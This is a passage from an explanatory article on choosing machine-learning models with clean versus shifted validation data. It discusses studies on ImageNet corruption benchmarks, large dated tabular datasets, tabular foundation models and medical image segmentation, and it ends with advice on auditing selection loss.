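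With CKA, they accepted a result 2 points worse on ImageNet-C in exchange for better clean accuracy, so they did not simply maximize the benchmark score. They also tested on other benchmarks, which lets readers check how far the gains carry over. ImageNetV2-C applies ImageNet-C's 15 distortion types to new photographs, and ImageNet-3DCC imitates distortions that depend on a scene's three-dimensional structure. The table gives the change in mCE, in percentage points, when they added their method to ResNet-50.

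| Benchmark | Added to ordinary training | Added to AugMix |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | −4.3 | −4.7 |
| ImageNetV2-C | −3.9 | −3.9 |
| ImageNet-3DCC | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| ImageNet-C-bar | −1.2 | +0.6 |

The improvement was almost as large on new photographs with the same distortion types, but much smaller on new types, and with AugMix it disappeared on the most dissimilar types. Design choices made on ImageNet-C may have contributed to this pattern, and so may the method itself, which uses images with altered contrast and added noise to decide which filters to keep. VGG19, an older network, was an exception, improving more on ImageNet-C-bar (3.5 points) than on ImageNet-C (1.9 points).

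## Large tables and medical images: how much clean selection costs

Developers can add noise to a photograph, but they have no comparable way to turn last year's bank transactions into next year's, so for tables of dated records they usually hold out the most recent rows for validation. Two studies from late 2026 measured how much accuracy on shifted data developers lose by validating on clean data. On tables with millions of rows, clean selection could make a model worse on later data as the training set grew, but in medical image segmentation, tuning on clean data lost little accuracy on average.

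### Eight tables with shifted test rows

In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) trained models on eight tables, repeatedly doubling the number of rows from 10,000 to 5.12 million. For seven of the tables, they also used a larger set, usually of about ten million rows. Four of the tables come from *TabReD* (2024), a benchmark of industrial data on which methods ranked differently on later rows than on a random split.

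Each table has two validation sets, one clean and one shifted. The clean rows come from the same period as the training rows. For seven tables, the shifted rows come from a later period, and the test rows come from an even later one.

| Data set | Training rows | Shifted validation rows | Shifted test rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight Delay | 2016–2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
| Weather | Up to late spring 2023 | June 2023 | July 2023 |
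| Cooking Time | Before 21 December 2023 | 21–27 December 2023 | From 28 December 2023 |
| Bank Fraud | Earlier transactions | Two weeks | The next two weeks |
| Jane Street (financial markets) | Earlier dates | 100 dates | The next 100 dates |
| Istella (web search) | Official training and validation parts | Some queries from the official test part | Other queries from the same part |

Unlike the other datasets, Istella is not split by time. Its shifted validation and test rows come from the same part of the collection, so choosing a model on those validation rows is oracle selection.

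The main comparison was between a plain neural network of fully connected layers, trained with Muon, and LightGBM, a program for boosted trees. LightGBM adds decision trees one at a time so that each corrects errors left by the earlier ones. For every table and training size, Rubachev and colleagues tried 100 settings of each model. They used either the clean or the shifted validation rows to decide when to stop training and which setting to keep, then tested the result on clean and shifted rows.

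### The loss grows with the training set

With small training sets, choosing models on clean or shifted validation rows usually made little difference to their scores on shifted data. The results began to differ at roughly a million training rows. Models chosen on shifted rows generally kept improving on shifted data or levelled off. Models chosen on clean rows kept improving on clean data, but on several tables their shifted scores got worse. The neural network was affected most, especially on Weather, Flight Delay and Cooking Time. LightGBM often just gained less from the extra data, or worsened less than the network did.

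The paper shows this comparison only in graphs, but its tables give exact scores for shifted selection. The scores for Weather and Cooking Time are root mean squared errors, which measure the typical size of a model's errors and give extra weight to large ones. The scores for Flight Delay are average precision, which measures how well a model ranks delayed flights above on-time ones.

| Data set and measure | Model | 10,000 rows | 1.28 million rows | Largest set |
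|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, error | Neural network | 1.6647 | 1.4627 | 1.4433 |
| | LightGBM | 1.6208 | 1.4330 | 1.4128 |
| Cooking Time, error | Neural network | 0.4897 | 0.4791 | 0.4764 |
| | LightGBM | 0.4891 | 0.4791 | 0.4773 |
| Flight Delay, average precision | Neural network | 0.3458 | 0.3663 | 0.3726 |
| | LightGBM | 0.3440 | 0.3612 | 0.3697 |

These scores give a rough estimate of the least that clean selection could have worsened performance. Suppose that the two selection rules did equally well at 1.28 million rows, and that the network chosen on clean rows got worse as the training set grew. At the largest training set size, the gap between the two networks would then be larger than the improvement in the network chosen on shifted rows over the same range. That improvement was 0.019 on Weather, 0.0027 on Cooking Time and 0.006 on Flight Delay, or between 0.6 and 1.7% of the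 score.

These losses are small, but the differences between methods on these tables are small too. With the largest training set, the nine methods that Rubachev and colleagues tuned on shifted rows differ by only 0.0032 on Cooking Time and 0.0068 on Flight Delay. A loss of the estimated size would be enough to move a method from near the top of the ranking to near the bottom.

At the larger training sizes, selecting on shifted data could improve shifted scores but lower clean ones, so a developer who expects future data to resemble the training period has reason to prefer clean selection.

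Rubachev et al. compare their results with the reversals that Teney et al. and Sanyal et al. found, but they did not test whether wrong labels or misleading features were the cause in their own experiments. They also did not vary early stopping and the choice of settings separately, so the graphs do not show which of the two did more harm.

### A sweep of 95,700 networks

A separate experiment shows one way the two kinds of validation favor different models. Rubachev and colleagues trained networks of 11 widths, with about 10,000 to 10 million weights. At each width they tried 100 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. They repeated this for all 87 combinations of table and training size, training 95,700 networks in total.

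Each network trained for 100,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. For each combination of width, table and training size, there were 100 settings with 100 checkpoints each, which gave a selection rule 10,000 candidates. The clean and shifted rules used the same training runs.

On clean data, wider networks did better on almost every table, and their advantage grew with the training set. A developer who tuned on clean rows would therefore choose larger networks as data accumulated. On shifted data, more training rows still helped, but more weights brought little or no consistent benefit. On most tables, a network with about 100,000 weights was enough to reach the best score on shifted data.

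In the sweep, a large network did about as well on shifted data as a moderate one when the learning rate, weight decay and checkpoint for each were also chosen on shifted rows. The damage in the main comparison may therefore come from combining a large network with a learning rate or stopping point that suits only the training period, rather than from size alone.

The main comparison also used an adaptive search, which proposes new settings similar to those that have scored well so far. When the score is clean accuracy, the search may never try the settings that work best on later data. Clean selection can then affect which candidates are trained as well as which one is chosen, so re-scoring the finished candidates would not reveal all the performance lost on later data.

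### Validation rows as context

Developers pre-train tabular foundation models on many tables, often artificial ones. To predict on a new table, a user supplies labelled rows as context, and the model's weights stay fixed. Since users don't tune the model by default, they commonly add the validation rows to the context instead of holding them out.

Rubachev and colleagues tested this with TabPFN v3.5 on three tables, restricting the training rows to make the shift stronger. For Flight Delay, they kept only flights from March to December 2020, during the pandemic, and still tested on 2024. For Weather, they kept the latest 10% of training rows, and for Cooking Time, the earliest 25%. They gave TabPFN between 5,000 and 40,000 validation rows as context, and used the same rows to choose a neural network's settings and checkpoint.

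The extra context helped TabPFN a lot when there were few training rows, and more validation rows helped more. But on all three tables, its scores on shifted data eventually got worse with more training rows. The neural network was generally more stable and even improved with more training rows, but it gained little from a larger validation set.

Dilution may explain part of this. If a context has 10,000 old rows and 40,000 recent ones, the recent rows make up 80% of it. With 640,000 old rows, they make up about 6%. A validation set used for selection keeps its full influence however large the training set becomes. The comparison does not establish that dilution is responsible, because the two models differ in many other ways.

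Some foundation models also got worse with more rows when the context contained no validation rows. For the medium version of a model called Kumo, average precision on Flight Delay fell from 0.363 with 80,000 rows to 0.351 with 640,000. Over the same range, the large version's error on Cooking Time rose from 0.4825 to 0.4852. TabPFN v3.5 improved on both tables. Without clean scores for the same runs, it is unclear whether the shift or the long context caused the decline. Either way, a developer could use later data to choose the number of context rows.

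Clean scores are still informative about these models in general. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested nine of them. All nine did worse under shift, by 0.003 to 0.060 depending on the kind of shift, but their clean and shifted performance had the same relation as in older tabular models.

### What a later validation period can support

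A validation period next to the test period supports a claim only about that particular drift. If a weather model is chosen on June data and passes a test on July data, it has handled the move from spring into summer, which is little evidence about how it would do in January. The test for the Cooking Time model is even narrower, since its developers would choose it on orders from Christmas week and test it on orders that start the day after. Each of these test sets contains tens of thousands of rows but covers only one stretch of time, so it provides much less evidence about drift in general than a reader might expect from the number of rows.

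Success under one kind of shift may not carry over to another. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) used boosted trees to predict approximate labels from gene activity in human cells. Within one cell line and time point, the model accounted for 37.7% of the variation in the labels. A model trained on a different cell line did almost as well, at 34.0%. But when the first model was tested on a later time point in its own cell line, $R^2$ fell to −0.155, worse than predicting the average label every time. Validating on a second cell line would not have revealed this failure.

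To claim that a model is robust over time, a researcher needs to test it on several periods at different distances from the training data, including any seasons or events that the claim covers. The validation period should be about as far from the end of the training data as the period of intended use. For a model that will run for a year without retraining, the week after the training data ends is too easy a test.

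Holding out the latest rows also means training on older data. For neural networks, Rubachev and colleagues suggest choosing the settings on the latest rows and then retraining with those rows included. The final network would then need a fixed stopping point, because the rows would no longer be available for early stopping. How best to divide recent data between training and selection remains an open question.

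A better validation split does not replace a better method. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025) introduced a method for adapting to change over time and tested it with several ways of splitting the data. The method was competitive under most of the splits, and the paper concludes that the effects of the method and the split are largely separate.

### Six searches on medical images

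Kutlusan and Li obtained a more reassuring result for clean selection. They used small training sets to train models to outline polyps in colonoscopy images (1,305 images), tumours in breast ultrasound (479) and skin lesions (2,075). They tested the models under shift on eight other image collections, most from other institutions.

Kutlusan and Li trained U-Nets, the standard networks for medical segmentation, from random weights. They compared these with DINOv2, a general image model pre-trained on 142 million photographs, which they adapted using methods that change few weights. These methods included BitFit, which trains only the bias terms (constants added inside each layer), and LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices whose size depends on a setting called the rank.

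They made every choice by the Dice score on clean validation images. They recorded scores on the shifted collections but did not use them until the choices were final. They then checked, for six searches, whether the choice made on clean images had also been the best under shift.

| Search | Clean choice | Shifted collections where another setting did better | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit learning rate, polyps | 0.001 | CVC-ColonDB, by 0.009 | 0 |
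| Plain U-Net learning rate, polyps | 0.001 | CVC-ColonDB and CVC-T | Not given |
| Residual U-Net learning rate, polyps | 0.003 | ETIS | Not given |
| BitFit learning rate, skin | 0.001 | PH2, by 0.008 | 0.002 |
| LoRA rank, breast | 32 | BUS-UCLM, by about 0.018, and BrEaST, by about 0.004 | About 0.011 |
| BitFit learning rate, breast | 0.003 | None | 0 |

In five of the six searches, the option selected on clean data was not the best on at least one shifted collection. The figures for the LoRA search come from the paper's results for 40 epochs of training, not from its account of the six searches. In those results, rank 16 scored about 0.723 on BUS-UCLM and rank 32 scored 0.705.

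The five-out-of-six figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because the criterion gets harder to meet with each added collection. If a clean choice had an 80% chance of being best on each of three independent collections, it would be best on all three only about half the time. A developer who will deploy one model at several hospitals should care more about the average across them.

The BitFit search on polyps shows how different the two criteria can be.

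| Learning rate | Clean validation | CVC-ColonDB | ETIS | CVC-T | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8866 | 0.7256 | 0.6509 | 0.8558 | 0.7441 |
| 0.003 | 0.8712 | 0.7293 | 0.5689 | 0.8273 | 0.7085 |
| 0.001 | 0.8958 | 0.7204 | 0.6867 | 0.8634 | 0.7568 |
| 0.0003 | 0.8826 | 0.6892 | 0.6604 | 0.8587 | 0.7361 |

The clean choice lost 0.009 on CVC-ColonDB but had the highest average. Clean validation ranked all four learning rates in the same order as the shifted average did. The three collections are not fully independent, because Kutlusan and Li found that all 60 images in CVC-T also appear in CVC-ColonDB. Without CVC-T, the clean choice still had the highest average, 0.704 against 0.688 for the next best.

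### The measurement floor

Most of these losses are too small to distinguish from chance. When Kutlusan and Li repeated one BitFit run on polyps with the same seed, the Dice score changed by up to 0.013 on shifted images and by 0.004 on validation images. The seed did not fix the order in which parallel processes altered the training images, and some calculations on the graphics processor could still vary from run to run.

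They adopted 0.013 as a measurement floor and did not interpret smaller differences between single runs. By this standard, the losses of 0.009 on CVC-ColonDB and 0.008 on PH2 are too small to interpret. The LoRA loss of 0.018 on BUS-UCLM is above the floor, but the average loss over both breast collections is below it. There was little reason to prefer rank 32 on clean score, since it led rank 16 by only about 0.008 on 54 validation images.

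The floor is uncertain because it comes from one repeated run in one of the three areas. Another pair of runs might have differed by 0.005 or 0.03. Kutlusan and Li describe it as a reference, not a limit that holds for every experiment, and suggest running three configurations three times each to estimate the variation properly. Until then, a loss below the floor could exist without being detected. The study shows that the clean choice was not the best choice for every hospital, but it does not establish whether clean selection causes a small average loss.

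### Why the answers differ

The obvious difference is training-set size. The largest medical training set has 2,075 images, while the loss from clean selection on tables began at around a million rows. Below that, Rubachev and colleagues also found little difference between the rules. But images and rows are not really comparable, because one image contains tens of thousands of pixels, each with its own label, and DINOv2 had already been trained on millions of photographs. Kutlusan and Li trained some models on fractions of their data but did not repeat the six searches at each size, so their results do not show whether the loss grows with the training set.

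A more severe shift does not explain why clean selection led to a larger loss on tables than on medical images. The shift between hospitals was severe enough that, with LoRA at rank 32, the Dice score fell from 0.888 on one clean polyp collection to 0.698 on ETIS, yet clean validation remained a good guide to the learning rate. A shift harms selection only if it changes the order of the candidates, and it can lower all their scores without doing so.

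The range of candidates probably matters more. Each medical search compared only four values of one setting after training had finished. The comparison on tables varied several settings at once, including network size, and also changed the data used for early stopping. With more candidates that differ in more ways, clean selection has more chances to pick one that does well only on clean data.

The medical results support this explanation. In breast ultrasound, the residual U-Net scored 0.824 on clean validation data, against 0.803 for DINOv2 with LoRA. On the two shifted collections, the U-Net averaged 0.622 and DINOv2 averaged 0.709. A developer who chose between them on clean data would lose 0.087 on the shifted collections, about eight times as much as in the LoRA search. Clean scores predicted shifted performance across architectures much better in Wenzel and colleagues' experiments,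 perhaps because they fine-tuned pre-trained networks throughout, whereas here only DINOv2 had been pre-trained.

*How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (2026) found a similar contrast in medical image classification. It tested methods that use unlabelled images to adapt a model to a new hospital or scanner. On a pair of brain-scan collections, a score based on the original data ranked the checkpoints of one such method fairly well; its rank correlation with accuracy on the new data was 0.57. When the candidates came from different methods, most of the selection scores tested had a weak or negative correlation with that accuracy. The paper therefore describes the loss as largely structural, meaning that switching to another of the tested scores would not remove it.

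The two main studies also measured loss against different baselines. Kutlusan and Li reported selection losses, which compare the clean choice with the best candidate. Rubachev and colleagues compared the clean choice with the choice made on shifted validation rows, which may not be the best candidate. This difference cannot explain the smaller loss on medical images, because comparing with the best candidate should, if anything, give a larger loss. Neither study isolates the effect of data size, severity of shift or range of candidates. Doing so would require repeating the same search at several training sizes and under several shifts, with narrow and wide pools of candidates.

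### An audit after the fact

Other researchers can copy Kutlusan and Li's check with little extra work. Before tuning, they fix the candidates, the selection rule and the shifted test sets. As each candidate finishes training, a program records its clean validation score and its score on every shifted set. The researchers choose a model on the clean score alone, before looking at any shifted scores. They then calculate the selection loss for each shifted set and for the average over all of them.

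Testing one polyp model on the three shifted collections takes 636 predictions, which adds around 0.4% to the computation used for training. This assumes that a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, so that 40 epochs on 1,305 images are equivalent to about 157,000 predictions. Saving checkpoints extends the audit to early stopping, which the six medical searches did not cover. Rubachev and colleagues recorded how every run in their sweep progressed, so other researchers could try new selection rules without retraining the models.

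A loss of 0.009 means little if repeated runs of the same setting can vary by 0.013. The average score of all the candidates is also a useful comparison, because it is the expected score of a random choice. For BitFit on polyps, that average is 0.736 under shift, so choosing the learning rate on clean data gained about 0.020 over choosing it at random.

Researchers may find in an audit that a rejected candidate was much better on shifted data. They can report this, but if they switch to that candidate, they have selected on test data and need a new shifted set for the final score.

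The same caution applies to a new selection rule inspired by an audit. Zaveri designed one using complete test results from two image data sets. The rule kept the 16 of 64 settings with the best clean validation accuracy, then picked the one whose accuracy across held-out training domains had the highest mean minus standard deviation. It was meant to combine good clean accuracy with stable performance across domains, but it gave no reliable improvement on data sets not used to design it.
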